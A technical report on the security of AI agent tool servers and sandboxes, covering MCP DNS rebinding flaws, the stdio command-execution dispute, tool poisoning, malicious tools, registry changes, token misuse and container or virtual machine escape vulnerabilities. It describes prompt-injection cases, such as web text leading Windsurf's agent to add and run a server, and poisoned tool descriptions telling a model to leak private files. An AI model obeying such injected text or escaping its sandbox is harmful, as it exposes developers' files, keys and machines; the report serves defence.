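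The TypeScript kit has a similar exception. Its function for creating a server with Express, a popular web framework, now includes the Host check when the server listens on localhost. Developers with a custom Express set-up have to add the check themselves, and vuln.today's *CVE-2025-66414* (2026) warns that upgrading alone does not protect them. A scanner that compares version numbers would still report an upgraded server without the check as fixed.

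Version 1.4.0 of the Rust kit, released on 9 April 2026, is stricter. By default, servers built with it accept only requests whose Host header names localhost, 127.0.0.1 or ::1 (the IPv6 loopback address). The developer of a public server has to list its real hostname or turn the check off. A developer who forgets to do this, or who upgrades a public server without reading the release notes, will quickly notice that it refuses legitimate requests. This version doesn't validate the Origin header, which is left as a follow-up task. It therefore blocks rebinding but doesn't meet the specification's literal requirement, and by itself it doesn't block CSRF.

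For users who cannot upgrade, the Rust advisory recommends a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests on the server's behalf and can reject unexpected Host headers. For the Python flaw, Red Hat's *CVE-2025-66416* lists no mitigation that meets the company's criteria, which include ease of use and suitability for many installations.

The severity scores differ more than the flaws do. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 7.6 under CVSS 4.0 for both the TypeScript and Python flaws, while OSV's *CVE-2026-63118* (2026) gives the Ruby flaw 6.9. The Ruby score is based on an attacker who can read data but not change it, even though the attacker can call the server's tools. The damage a rebound page can do depends on which tools the server offers, and the people scoring a kit cannot know that.

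### A new check that allows everything

CVE-2026-11624 is a missing host check in Google's database tool server, MCP Toolbox for Databases. It affects versions before 0.25.0, according to CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Version 0.25.0 added a setting for permitted hosts alongside the existing one for permitted origins. Both default to a wildcard that accepts any value, and the server prints a warning at startup if either is still a wildcard.

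According to INCIBE's record, Google wanted to avoid breaking existing installations. This concern is legitimate, since people may run a database server on a shared machine under a name that Google cannot predict, and a strict default would cut off their agents after a routine upgrade. But an operator who upgrades and changes nothing else remains exposed, and probably nobody reads the startup warning when another program launches the server in the background.

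The vulnerability record treats version 0.25.0 as fixed. By the standard applied to the TypeScript kit, that version would still count as vulnerable, because the kit also had a setting that blocked rebinding and received a CVE because the setting was off. The Toolbox could have turned the check on only when the server listens on localhost, as the kits do, which would not have affected most shared installations. Defenders have to inspect the server's settings, because the version number does not show whether the check is active.

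The same product had a second flaw, which GCVE's *CVE-2026-9739* (2026) also describes as DNS rebinding. When the developers added the two settings, they left a fixed CORS header in the code for the older SSE transport. That header allowed any website to read the reply across origins, without DNS rebinding. Operators therefore need to check every transport their server still supports.

### When the server looks up the name twice

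A second form of DNS rebinding needs no browser and targets programs that fetch URLs, such as the tools open to server-side request forgery. To prevent such attacks, a program may look up the host name first and reject the request if the IP address is private. If it then passes the original URL to its HTTP library, the library looks up the name again. An attacker who controls the name's DNS records can return a harmless public address for the first lookup and an internal one for the second.

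The program has checked one address and connected to another. Checking the Host or Origin header of incoming requests does not help, because the dangerous request is outgoing. The Model Context Protocol guidance suggests pinning, which means connecting to the exact address returned by the first lookup. It also recommends applying the same checks to redirects and sending requests through an egress proxy that blocks internal destinations.

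The guidance discusses this attack mainly as a danger to MCP clients, which fetch several web addresses supplied by a server during login. Tool servers that fetch pages face it too. The IETF draft *draft-mohiuddin-mcp-security-considerations-00*, an individual proposal submitted to the internet standards body, cites public reports about a fetching server in the MCP project's repository. According to the draft, that server passed web addresses to its HTTP client without checking the IP address, which attackers could exploit through rebinding and redirects. If the server made no check, an attacker could supply an internal address directly, without rebinding. Rebinding matters once a check is in place, so a developer who adds one should pin the address from the start.

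### Browser prompts and evidence of exploitation

Browsers have begun to restrict websites' requests to local networks. Since version 142, released in October 2025, Chrome asks the user for permission before a public website can connect to a device on the local network or to the user's own machine. The restriction depends on the address the browser connects to, so a matching host name does not bypass it. But a tool server still needs its own check, because users can click "Allow" without knowing what is listening on their laptop, and not every browser may have this protection.

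There is little public evidence that criminals have used rebinding against tool servers. For CVE-2026-9739, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded exploitation as "none" on 28 May 2026. For the TypeScript flaw, vuln.today lists an estimated 0.03% probability of exploitation within the next 30 days. mcp-security-workshop's *MCP Vulnerability Catalog* (2026) includes DNS rebinding among its attack classes, but it counts researchers' demonstrations as well as real attacks.

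A small attack would probably not appear in these records. The agent's record does not include the requests, and a server that never reads the Host header is unlikely to log it. An operator who turns on the Host check and logs rejected requests would at least see later attempts.

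## Approval and identity between agents and tool servers

DNS rebinding can work without the developer approving anything. When she installs a tool server, though, her client usually asks for permission first. A single approval may let the server run on her laptop for months. How well it protects her depends on what the permission dialog showed her and whether that information stays accurate.

### What a user approves

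An approval can cover quite different things, and each of them leaves something open.

| What the user approves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A server's name | Which package or address the name leads to next month |
| A tool's description | Whether the code does what the description promises |
| A command line | What the program does once it starts, and often which version the command downloads |
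| A package version and its digest, a fingerprint computed from the files | Whether those files are harmful, and what they download later |
| The address of a remote server | Which code runs there, since the operator can replace it at any time |

The Model Context Protocol requires clients that offer one-click installation of local servers to show the exact command with all its arguments, warn that it runs code on the user's system, and wait for explicit approval. This shows the developer which program will start, but not what it does. Many of these commands name a package to download and run, so the commands for a legitimate server and a malicious one can differ by a single word.

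Frequent approval dialogs can lead people to accept requests without reading them. Huang and colleagues describe this approval fatigue as a particular problem in work with many tool calls. An approval screen may also omit some of the text that the model receives.

### The dispute over starting local servers

An application starts a tool server over stdio by running a command. It passes the name of a program and a list of arguments to a function in the official SDKs, which starts the program. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, calls this a critical flaw in the protocol's design, inherited by everyone who builds on the SDKs. Anthropic had told OX before publication that the behaviour was expected.

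The two sides agree on the mechanics. OX's researchers first noticed the behaviour in GPT Researcher, an agent whose users could configure their own stdio server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, any command entered there ran on the machine hosting the agent. If the command did not start a tool server, the user got an error message only after the command had run. The security firm Cantina reproduces the corresponding code from the TypeScript kit, which starts the program directly, without a shell. Avoiding the shell is the usual fix for command injection, but it does not help here because whoever fills in the configuration chooses the whole program.

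OX also argues, with good evidence, that outsiders can often supply the configuration. LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, let anyone who could open its web interface add a stdio server without logging in, and OX Security found 915 installations on the public internet. Letta, a hosted platform for building agents, offered only network transports in its web form, but the software behind the form also accepted stdio configurations, which OX used to run commands on Letta's production servers.

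OX concludes from these cases that the kits are at fault. It proposed that developers define the permitted commands in advance and let users choose among them, or set a flag stating that the application allows arbitrary commands. The best argument for this view is that the same mistake turned up in many independent products. OX reports more than 30 disclosures and lists only three of ten affected products as patched, whereas a change to the kits would reach new releases of all of them. Many developers probably do not realise that a form field for a "server configuration" lets whoever fills it in run any program.

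Anthropic's best argument is that a function for starting programs cannot know whether its caller chose the right one. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes the company as saying that the design "does represent a secure default". Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes the same position: a malicious stdio server can already execute code because the client has started it, and the transport is not a sandbox. LangChain, whose adapter hands configurations to the kit unchanged, also told OX that application authors have to validate untrusted input. The vulnerability records in OX's list support this division of responsibility, since every one of them names an application and none names an official kit. (OX counts ten records, but two products in its list share a number.)

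The application should check the command because it has access to information about where the command came from. The kit receives only the command, and the same command can be legitimate in a developer's own file but an attack when a stranger submits it through a web form. The official kits did receive CVEs for leaving DNS rebinding protection off, but these are weak support for OX's position because the kits could detect a suspicious request in that case by checking its Host header.

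OX also overstates what a change to the kits would achieve. It suggests a list of allowed commands as a possible fix, but Flowise, another tool for building agents, already had such a list and also removed special characters. OX bypassed both by argument injection, using an option of a permitted program. A list of complete commands, including arguments, would have blocked this attack, but users could then add only servers the operator had foreseen. The flag would at least have made developers stop and think, but general-purpose coding agents would have to turn it on because their users expect to be able to add any server.

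### Who writes the configuration

Most of the dispute turns on who wrote the command and whether anyone responsible for the machine could refuse it.

| Who writes the configuration | Case | Who could refuse the command |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, on her own laptop | The intended use | The developer |
| A customer of a hosted platform | Letta | The platform, whose machine runs the command |
| Any visitor to a web interface | LangFlow | The operator of that installation |
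| The agent, after reading an attacker's text | Windsurf | The user, if the client shows her the change |
| A publisher in a public registry | OX's malicious test entry, which 9 of 11 registries accepted | The registry, or the user who installs the server |

Anthropic told OX that the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That is true of coding assistants on a user's own machine, where a configuration file lists the servers, but not of LangFlow or Letta, where a stranger or a customer submits the command and nobody asks the machine's owner. Even where it applies, permission to change a file protects users only if they see the new command and understand that it will run.

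Windsurf, a coding assistant, failed on this point. Its agent could edit the file that listed its own tool servers. According to OX, hostile text on a web page led the agent to add an entry without showing the user the change, and Windsurf immediately ran the new command. OX also lists Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but says only Windsurf could be exploited without any user action. Anthropic's answer is strongest for the other four.

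OX's figures for the scale of the problem also need care. It reports more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. flyingpenguin lists 73 million downloads for the Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a total of 152 million. LiteLLM and FastMCP build on the kit, so one installation may be counted twice, and a download count doesn't show whether an outsider can write the configuration. OX's best-supported figure is the six live platforms on which it ran commands.

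Anthropic has since updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters, according to ITPro, but it still leaves the responsibility with developers. Anthropic also no longer makes decisions about the protocol alone, since it had donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Meanwhile, defenders should trace every route by which text can reach the command and argument fields, including web forms that hide the stdio option, and keep the agent from editing the file that lists its servers.

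### Clients that trust a server's replies

CVE-2025-6514, a vulnerability in the mcp-remote client, let a remote tool server run commands on a developer's laptop by sending a crafted login address. A developer who connects only to a remote server may therefore be wrong to assume that none of its operator's code will run on her machine. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) notes that a server that was not hostile at first could also send such an address after being compromised.

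The developer had agreed to use the server's tools, but her approval did not extend to running commands the server chose. The flaw arose because the client did not check the address. Some clients create the same danger by using a shell to open the login page in a browser. The protocol's guidance now requires clients to open addresses without a shell and to reject any that contain a script or point to a local file. Clients must accept only HTTPS addresses, except that HTTP is allowed for login servers on the user's own machine during development.

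A script in a login address is dangerous even without a shell. Some web-based clients use a local helper program, called a proxy, to start stdio servers. If such a client opens a login address containing a script, the script runs inside the client and can steal the token the client uses to communicate with the proxy. The script can then use the proxy to start any program. The guidance recommends isolating the programs that the proxy starts and asking for additional authorization before dangerous commands.

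### Tool poisoning

A client that handles every address correctly still passes the server's tool descriptions to the model. In tool poisoning, the publisher hides instructions in those descriptions, such as an instruction to read a private file and put its contents into an argument of a later tool call.

A poisoned tool can influence an agent even if the model never calls it, because the tool's description sits in the same prompt as the user's request and the descriptions of every other tool. The description can therefore affect calls to servers that the developer has good reason to trust. It is also present from the first message, whereas a malicious bug report takes effect only after the agent fetches it.

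Huang and colleagues tested seven clients against four kinds of tool poisoning. Five of the clients did not check tool descriptions before passing them on, and the protocol does not require them to. Six of the seven ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet the attacks had different results on different clients. Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their results show that clients matter, but comparing the two effects would require varying both the client and the model.

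### Tools whose code does more than they say

A tool with an honest-looking description can also contain harmful code. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 things such code could do, including copying the agent's stored memory to a remote machine, misusing login details it finds, deleting records and encrypting files. A local tool generally cannot see the user's prompt or the agent's trajectory unless the model passes them as arguments, but it inherits the agent's access to files, where the memory and login details are often stored.

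Hu and colleagues tested how easily an attacker could produce such tools by having coding models write them. An automatic verifier discarded tools that did not work or were too similar to earlier ones, leaving 1,300 tools with a single harmful function each, 100 for each of 13 behaviours. The team also added harmful functions to 5,727 real tools from public marketplaces while preserving the tools' normal functions. With four commercial models, the average cost per successful tool ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 US cents.

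Users cannot tell from a modified tool's correct answer what else its code did. Filters that read tool descriptions don't help either, because the descriptions contain nothing suspicious. Hu and colleagues report that existing code scanners missed many malicious tools and raised many false alarms. The study does not measure how common such tools are in the marketplaces, because the team made the samples itself.

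Malicious tools resemble Trojan horses, useful programs with a hidden harmful function that have always relied on users installing them willingly. Hu and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they call these tools a new form of malware because they run as part of the agent's normal work, while traditional malware exploits vulnerabilities. With agents, however, the user no longer decides when the program runs, and the program may find an agent's stored memory and keys on the same disk.

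### How servers change after approval

Even a careful review covers a server only as it was on the day of the review. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026, with their 72,606 published versions. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or remote address between versions.

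Kraishan classes a change as silent when the identifiers stay the same but the meaning or destination changes, and 40.6% of the 8,900 servers had at least one such change. This figure probably overstates the danger. A rewritten description counts even if the author only corrected a typo, and 36.4% of the servers had rewritten theirs. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so many authors were probably still editing a new entry before anyone had approved it.

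The 370 servers that kept their name but moved to a different host deserve more attention. Kraishan supposes that most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover, and the protocol does not notify users of either. A client that stored the old address may keep using it, while one that looks up the name again will send its messages, and perhaps its credentials, to the new host.

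The registry holds a general description of each server but not its tool definitions, which include the descriptions that the model reads. A publisher could therefore poison a tool after approval without leaving a trace in the registry, so the census cannot measure how often this happens.

### Missing authentication, and how the census corrected severity

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 of the servers for patterns that suggest eight kinds of weakness. To see how often the scanner was right, he checked 42 findings by hand in each category except tool poisoning, which had none. He then multiplied the share of servers flagged by the share of checked findings that were correct. The results for the four categories he rates as high severity are as follows.

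| Weakness | Servers flagged | Findings confirmed by hand | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | 9.57% | 30 of 42 | 6.83% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 7 of 42 | 0.18% |
| Forwarding a caller's access token | 0.68% | 33 of 42 | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | None | Nothing to check | Not available |

Together, these weaknesses affected 11.14% of the servers before the correction and about 7.6% after it. Missing authentication accounts for most of this share, but that category also includes servers that listen on all network addresses or accept requests from web pages of any origin. Kraishan examined code rather than running servers, so the figure is not comparable with Padilla's 91.8%, which covered only servers open to anyone.

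Kraishan regards the corrected figures as lower bounds, since they exclude false alarms but do not account for flaws the scanner missed. He inspected 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two contained a real problem. If these files were typical of the nearly 249,000 in the census, the scanner would have missed problems in around 4,000 files, almost as many as the 4,719 findings it reported. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two cases, and one person did all the checking.

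Kraishan found no tool poisoning and gives an upper limit of 0.027% for obvious cases, based on all 14,353 servers. But the scanner looked for poisoning in tool definitions, which it recovered from only 4,238 of 13,051 code repositories. Counting only those repositories raises the limit to about 0.09%. Obvious poisoning still appears to be rare in the registry, but the scanner could not recognise disguised instructions.

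A server's popularity is not a reliable substitute for this kind of inspection. The most-starred tenth of servers on GitHub had the lowest share of high-severity findings, 7.5% before correction, but the share did not fall steadily as popularity rose. Servers that had changed silently had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that silent changes and high-severity findings both reflect careless development, so frequent changes may be a useful warning sign even when each one is harmless.

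### What pinning and signatures can show

Version pinning limits a client to one version of a package. A version number alone doesn't protect against the package registry replacing the files behind it, so a stricter client also stores the package's digest. Kraishan recommends that clients record the digest and the remote host on first use and alert the user if either changes. He also wants the MCP registry to keep a history of tool definitions and to require new consent when a server moves to another host.

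Pinning keeps the developer on the same files as before, even if they were malicious from the start. A pinned program can also download new code when it runs, which is one of the 13 behaviours in MalTool. For a remote server, the client can pin the host but cannot check the code running there. Pinning also delays fixes. A developer who had pinned Anthropic's Git server after the December fixes would have missed the next fix until she changed the pin.

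A client could also store a digest of the tool descriptions and ask for approval again when the digest changes. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), servers should now list their tools in a fixed order, which is meant to improve caching but also makes this comparison easier. The check would detect instructions added to a description after approval, a form of what practitioners call a rug pull, but not changes made only to the code.

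A publisher can sign a tool definition with a private key, and the client then uses the matching public key to check that the definition came from the holder of the private key and has not changed since it was signed. This helps against impostors who offer a tool under a trusted name. Huang and colleagues mention a proposal by Bhatt and colleagues to tie tool definitions to OAuth, both to guard against such impostors and to prevent rug pulls. But a dishonest publisher can sign a poisoned description, and the signature will be valid. Signing the code as well would identify its publisher but would not show that the code is safe.

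### The confused deputy

Tool servers also need to identify the user behind each request. Suppose the developer's company runs two remote tool servers, one for its calendar and one for its private bug tracker. She logs in once and receives an access token, a string that gives anyone who presents it her access rights. Her agent sends the same token to both servers.

An attacker who breaks into the calendar server can copy the developer's token and send it to the bug tracker's server. That server confirms that the token is genuine and has not expired, but does not check whether it was issued for that server, and then deletes bug reports in the developer's name. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy because it has authority to act for one party and uses it for another.

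A related mistake is token passthrough, in which the tool server accepts a token meant for the bug tracker and forwards it unchanged, without checking who should be using it. Anyone with a stolen tracker token can then use it through the tool server, and the tracker's logs may not show that the tool server made the requests. Token passthrough is the third row of the census table. Both problems that Kraishan's scanner missed were cases of it, so the corrected share of 0.54% may well be too low.

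A tool server can also become a confused deputy by sharing one identity among all its clients. Some servers connect agents to another company's service and present the same client identity to that company's login page for every agent program. After the user approves access once, a browser cookie records the approval, and the login page may skip the approval step from then on. An attacker who has registered a client with the tool server can then send the user a link. If she follows it, the login page accepts the cookie in place of a new approval, and the tool server sends the resulting authorization code to the attacker, who can exchange it for access in her name.

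To prevent this, the protocol's guidance requires the tool server itself to ask for the user's approval before sending her to the other company's login page. It must do this for every new client and show the client's name, the permissions requested and the address that will receive the code. That address must exactly match the one the client registered.

### The protocol's authorization rules

The main rule against shared tokens ties each token to its audience, the service for which the login system issued it. Model Context Protocol requires the client to name the intended server whenever it requests a token, which works only if the login system supports such requests. According to the protocol's *Security Considerations*, the server must reject any token that was not issued for it. In the example, the bug tracker would then reject the calendar server's token.

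A tool server also must not pass the client's token to another service. To use a bug tracker, for example, it needs a separate token. The guidance recommends starting with few permissions and asking for more when a task requires them, which limits the damage if someone steals a token.

The July 2026 revision added protections against confusing one login system with another. If a login reply identifies its sender, the client must check that the sender is the login system it expected before exchanging the authorization code for a token. Clients must also store their credentials for each login system separately and never reuse them with another. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the revision as turning the lessons of confused-deputy failures into "non-negotiable requirements".

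The Model Context Protocol only advises login systems to identify themselves, and if they don't, the client has no identity to compare. Authorization as a whole also remains optional in the current revision, as WorkOS (2026) points out. WorkOS, which sells authentication services, adds that developers still widely fail to name the server or check the audience, although the protocol has required clients to name the server since June 2025. Before the current revision, the protocol advised stdio servers to take credentials from their environment instead of following the authorization rules.

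Verifying an agent's identity and token does not stop an attacker from manipulating the agent into misusing its access. If a malicious bug report persuades the model to delete other reports, the tool server receives a valid request from the developer's own client. Approving servers one at a time also misses part of this danger. Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session. For example, one server may supply private data, another a stranger's text, and a third a way to send messages out.

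The same post discusses a suggestion that the host should block outgoing actions, or ask for explicit approval, once an agent has read untrusted content. To do this, the host has to know which tools read private data and which can send it out. If the host relies on the servers' own labels, a dishonest publisher can leave them off.

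## What containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines isolate

Approvals and access tokens control which tool servers start and which requests they accept. A sandbox limits what a program can do once it is running, and the strength of that limit depends largely on which kernel handles the program's system calls.

When the agent runs the developer's tests, the test program asks a kernel to open files, reserve memory and start other programs. In a container, the laptop's own kernel handles these calls. In a user-space kernel such as gVisor, an ordinary program that imitates a kernel handles most of them. A virtual machine contains a complete kernel of its own. (From here on, "host" means the machine that runs a sandbox, not the AI application that the Model Context Protocol calls a host.)

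A program that exploits a flaw in the host's kernel can take over the whole machine. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) counts about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel over the two years to May 2026, compared with 11 in the five sandbox engines it covers. Sandboxed code probably cannot reach many of the kernel flaws, but it can reach far more of them from a container than from a virtual machine.

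### Containers

A container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine. On Linux, the host's kernel creates this view with namespaces, which give the group its own list of processes, file tree and network interfaces. Other kernel features limit the group's memory and processor time. A program called a container runtime, often runc, sets this up and then starts the code.

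Containers usually also have a system-call filter, called seccomp on Linux, that rejects calls most programs don't need. Docker's default filter is fairly permissive, and a version from this year allows 361 calls unconditionally. Every allowed call goes straight to the host's kernel, so a flaw in the code that handles any of them could let a program escape the container.

### gVisor and small virtual machines

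Google's gVisor puts a program called the Sentry between the sandboxed code and the host. The Sentry carries out most Linux system calls itself and relies on the host's kernel for only a limited set. For some calls, such as those that set up io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data, it returns an error, as if the calls did not exist. Attackers have repeatedly exploited io_uring in the Linux kernel, so leaving it out removes that danger, but programs that depend on it will not work. An attacker trying to escape gVisor generally has to take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in the part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can reach.

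A virtual machine runs its own kernel on virtual hardware. The processor keeps the memory of this "guest" separate from the host's, and a program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, supplies devices such as a disk and a network card. A microVM is a virtual machine with few devices, so it starts faster and has less code to attack. Amazon Web Services (AWS) develops one called Firecracker. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) explains that a companion program, the jailer, also confines the monitor with ordinary Linux process isolation, in case code breaks out of the virtual machine.

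Code that exploits the guest's kernel controls only the guest. To escape the guest, it must also exploit a flaw in the virtual machine monitor or in KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines.

Firecracker and gVisor also use seccomp, but to restrict Firecracker's monitor and gVisor's Sentry, whereas a container's filter restricts the sandboxed code itself. Firecracker's filter allows the monitor 55 system calls to the host kernel. This limits what an attacker who has taken over the monitor can do, but it doesn't limit the calls that code in the guest can make to its own kernel.

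### Landlock and Seatbelt

Some sandboxes run the code as an ordinary process under a policy that the host's kernel enforces. The code gets no separate kernel or separate view of the machine. Linux provides Landlock for this, and macOS provides Seatbelt. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses Landlock rules to control which folders a process can read or change and which TCP ports it can use, and adds seccomp for system calls that Landlock does not cover. Older kernels support fewer of these rules, so Sandlock refuses to run on Linux versions before 6.12 instead of silently enforcing less.

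This approach suits a developer's laptop because it needs no administrator rights or disk image. It also starts quickly. Wang and Zheng give a startup time of about 6 milliseconds for Sandlock, compared with 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so developers would notice a slow sandbox and might turn it off.

The weakness is that the code still makes system calls to the host's kernel. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel vulnerabilities from their threat model. Sandlock can stop a test script from opening the developer's login keys, but not from exploiting a kernel flaw through a system call that the policy permits.

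Policy-based sandboxes are therefore hard to rank. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) accepts that containers isolate less well than microVMs but argues that the comparison with Seatbelt depends on the threat model. A precise rule about folders may protect a developer from an agent that carelessly deletes files better than a virtual machine with her whole home directory mounted inside it. The virtual machine is the better choice against a program carrying a kernel exploit.

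### Five products compared

In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five sandbox products for AI-generated code on one physical Linux server, with each product at its default settings. They assumed that the operator controls and trusts the infrastructure but does not trust the code running on it. They left out attacks between customers sharing a machine, attacks on management software, and side channels, which reveal data through effects such as timing. They did not try to break out of any sandbox, so their results show what an attacker could reach but not whether an attack would succeed.

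| Product | Engine | Host system calls the filter allows | Kinds of host call seen in a data-analysis test | Exploit primitives reachable, of 14 | Host details leaked, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gvisor | gVisor (user-space kernel) | 84 | 41 | 5 | 2 |
| e2b | Firecracker (microVM) | 55 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| microsandbox | libkrun (microVM) | No filter | 25 | 11 | 0 |
| daytona | runc (container) | No filter | 62 | 11 | 10 |
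| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor (microVM) | Unknown; filter on 32 of 33 threads | 8 | 12 | 1 |

The last column shows the clearest differences between the designs. Code in daytona could read the serial numbers of the host's disks and the exact version of its kernel, which an attacker can use to choose exploits. These leaks occur because daytona shares the host's kernel. The two leaks in gVisor, the host's total memory and the product name of its hardware, come from files that the Sentry does not yet imitate. The one leak in arrakis, the processor's model name, depends on a setting.

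Daytona's results partly reflect its own design choices and should not be generalized to all containers. Its software started every container in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off the default system-call filter and AppArmor, another Linux access control. Operators had to change Daytona's source code to add five of the seven protective layers in the study. Prasakis reports that Daytona moved its code to private repositories in June 2026, and he now lists it as offering either a shared kernel or a microVM, so current customers may be using a quite different system.

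### Why a virtual machine came last

An exploit primitive is an operation that known attacks have relied on, such as loading a small program into the kernel or opening the device that creates virtual machines. Andronchik and Lokhmakov chose 14 primitives and tested from inside each sandbox whether a kernel accepted them. Judged by the number accepted, arrakis did worst and daytona second worst.

But the count does not distinguish between host and guest kernels. In daytona, a reachable primitive leads into the host's kernel, and a successful exploit can take over the host. In arrakis, the same primitive usually leads into the guest's kernel, where a successful exploit gives the attacker control of a machine that was meant to be disposable. Andronchik and Lokhmakov note that a reachable primitive is not necessarily exploitable and that the outcome depends on the guest's kernel version, but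 their ranking still puts both cases on the same scale.

Arrakis let ordinary programs in the guest access /dev/kvm, the device for creating virtual machines, and it answered three harmless queries as a working device would. Code in the guest could therefore probably start a nested virtual machine. This would run complicated code in the host's own KVM, giving an attacker more code to attack. Arrakis should close this access unless users need it. Closing it would lower Arrakis's score only to 11, the same as daytona's, even though a guest program would still have an extra kernel between it and the host.

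A likely reason for e2b's better score of 7 is that its disk image gives ordinary users little access to devices, whereas arrakis and microsandbox run the code as root, the administrator account with full privileges. The study instead credits Firecracker's tight filter, but that filter applies to the monitor and does not check the guest's system calls.

In the same study, arrakis comes first on another measure, the number of kinds of system call made to the host. During the data-analysis test, its monitor made only 8 kinds, while daytona's container made 62. This measure also has limits, since an attacker would not stick to the calls that a normal workload needs. But it does measure contact with the host's kernel, which the primitive count mostly does not do for virtual machines.

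### Flaws in the virtual machine monitors

With a separate kernel, the boundary is the virtual machine monitor, which can also have bugs. Andronchik and Lokhmakov list two "escape-class" flaws in Firecracker and one in Cloud Hypervisor, all disclosed in 2026. A sandbox escape occurs when code inside a sandbox has an effect outside it that the sandbox was meant to prevent. By that definition, only two of the three flaws are escapes, but so is a fourth that Andronchik and Lokhmakov classify as a leak.

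The most serious Firecracker flaw, CVE-2026-5747, was in the code that connects virtual devices over PCI. A guest could change certain device settings after the device had started, which made Firecracker write outside the memory reserved for those settings. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a guest user with root privileges could crash the monitor or possibly run code on the host. Running code required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel, and the PCI connection is off by default. AWS fixed the flaw in versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 after a report from Anthropic. GCVE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) lists exploitation as "none".

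Firecracker's tight system-call filter limits the requests that a hijacked monitor can make to the host's kernel. It could not have prevented this error, because the error happened in the monitor's own memory.

The other Firecracker flaw, CVE-2026-1386, was in the jailer. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes the attacker as a local user on the host who can write to the jailer's folders. That user could plant a symbolic link there to overwrite other files on the host when the jailer started. The attack starts outside the virtual machine, so it is not a virtual machine escape.

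In Cloud Hypervisor, by contrast, a guest could trigger the flaw itself. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45782* (2026) explains that overlapping disk requests could make the monitor free memory that the host's kernel was still using. The record scores the flaw at 8.9. Andronchik and Lokhmakov report that the default configuration was vulnerable and that the project's advisory describes a full escape as possible. Versions 51.2 and 52.0 contain the fix.

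The flaw they classify as a leak, CVE-2026-27211, let a guest read files on the host. Cloud Hypervisor detected a virtual disk's format from the beginning of the disk, which the guest could rewrite. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-27211* explains that a guest could make its disk look like a format that refers to a second file, name a host file as that second file, and receive its contents after a reboot. The guest could read any file that the monitor had permission to read. Like Anthropic's Git server, Cloud Hypervisor let untrusted input choose a path without the necessary check. The developers added an option to control a disk's references to other files. Even a flaw that only leaks files can seriously harm a developer whose login keys are stored on the host's disk.

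### Why runc keeps having the same kind of flaw

All four runc flaws that Andronchik and Lokhmakov found in their two-year period were escapes, as were 13 of the 16 in runc's whole history. Three of these escapes became public together in November 2025. Sarai (2025) explains in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* that all three let an attacker bypass runc's limits on writing to /proc, a folder of special files through which the kernel reports its state and accepts settings.

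While runc prepares a container, it works with high privileges on files that the container's contents can influence. If an attacker replaces one of these files with a symbolic link at the right moment, runc's next step affects whatever the link points to. Tool servers make the same mistake when they check a path and then open a different one, as described earlier, but runc can change the host's kernel settings.

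One of the three is a variant of a flaw from 2019. The 2019 fix made runc check that it was writing to a real /proc file, but not that it was the right one, so an attacker could redirect the write to a different real file. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) attributes the newer flaw to an incomplete fix. Sarai writes that the maintainers knew such an attack was possible and were working on a more thorough fix when they received the report. He also notes that two other runtimes, youki and crun, had similar flaws, so switching runtimes would not have helped much.

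The attacks require a container that starts with custom mounts, which attach files and folders to it. A test script in a running container cannot set these mounts, but an attacker can specify them in a Dockerfile, the recipe for building a container image. Coding agents routinely write Dockerfiles and build from them, so permission to build containers gives an agent a way to reach these flaws that it would not have if confined to an ordinary container.

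Besides updating, operators can run containers in a user namespace, which maps the container's root account to an unprivileged account on the host. Sarai recommends this against two of the flaws, and recommends running runc itself without root privileges against the third. The maintainers of LXC, another container system, consider any container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure.

### How long fixes take to arrive

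A fix in the engine helps only when the sandbox product adopts it. According to Andronchik and Lokhmakov, runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor nearly always released a fix on the day they announced the flaw. The long delays came from products that had pinned an old version of their engine.

Arrakis had used Cloud Hypervisor 44.0 since February 2025, a period of more than 471 days in which 12 newer versions came out. Both Cloud Hypervisor flaws affect version 44.0. When the study ended, a fix for the file-reading flaw had been available for at least 90 days, and a fix for the memory flaw for a week.

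For self-hosted e2b, the study reports a build of Firecracker 1.14.1 that had not changed since 17 April 2025, or 399 days. The version and the date cannot both be right, because version 1.14.1 contains the fix for the jailer flaw that AWS announced on 23 January 2026, and the study says Firecracker's fixes were released on the day of the announcement. If the version is correct, the build was at most about four months old. It still lacked the PCI fix, which had been out for 44 days. Whether that exposed anyone depends on whether e2b had turned on the PCI connection, which the study does not report.

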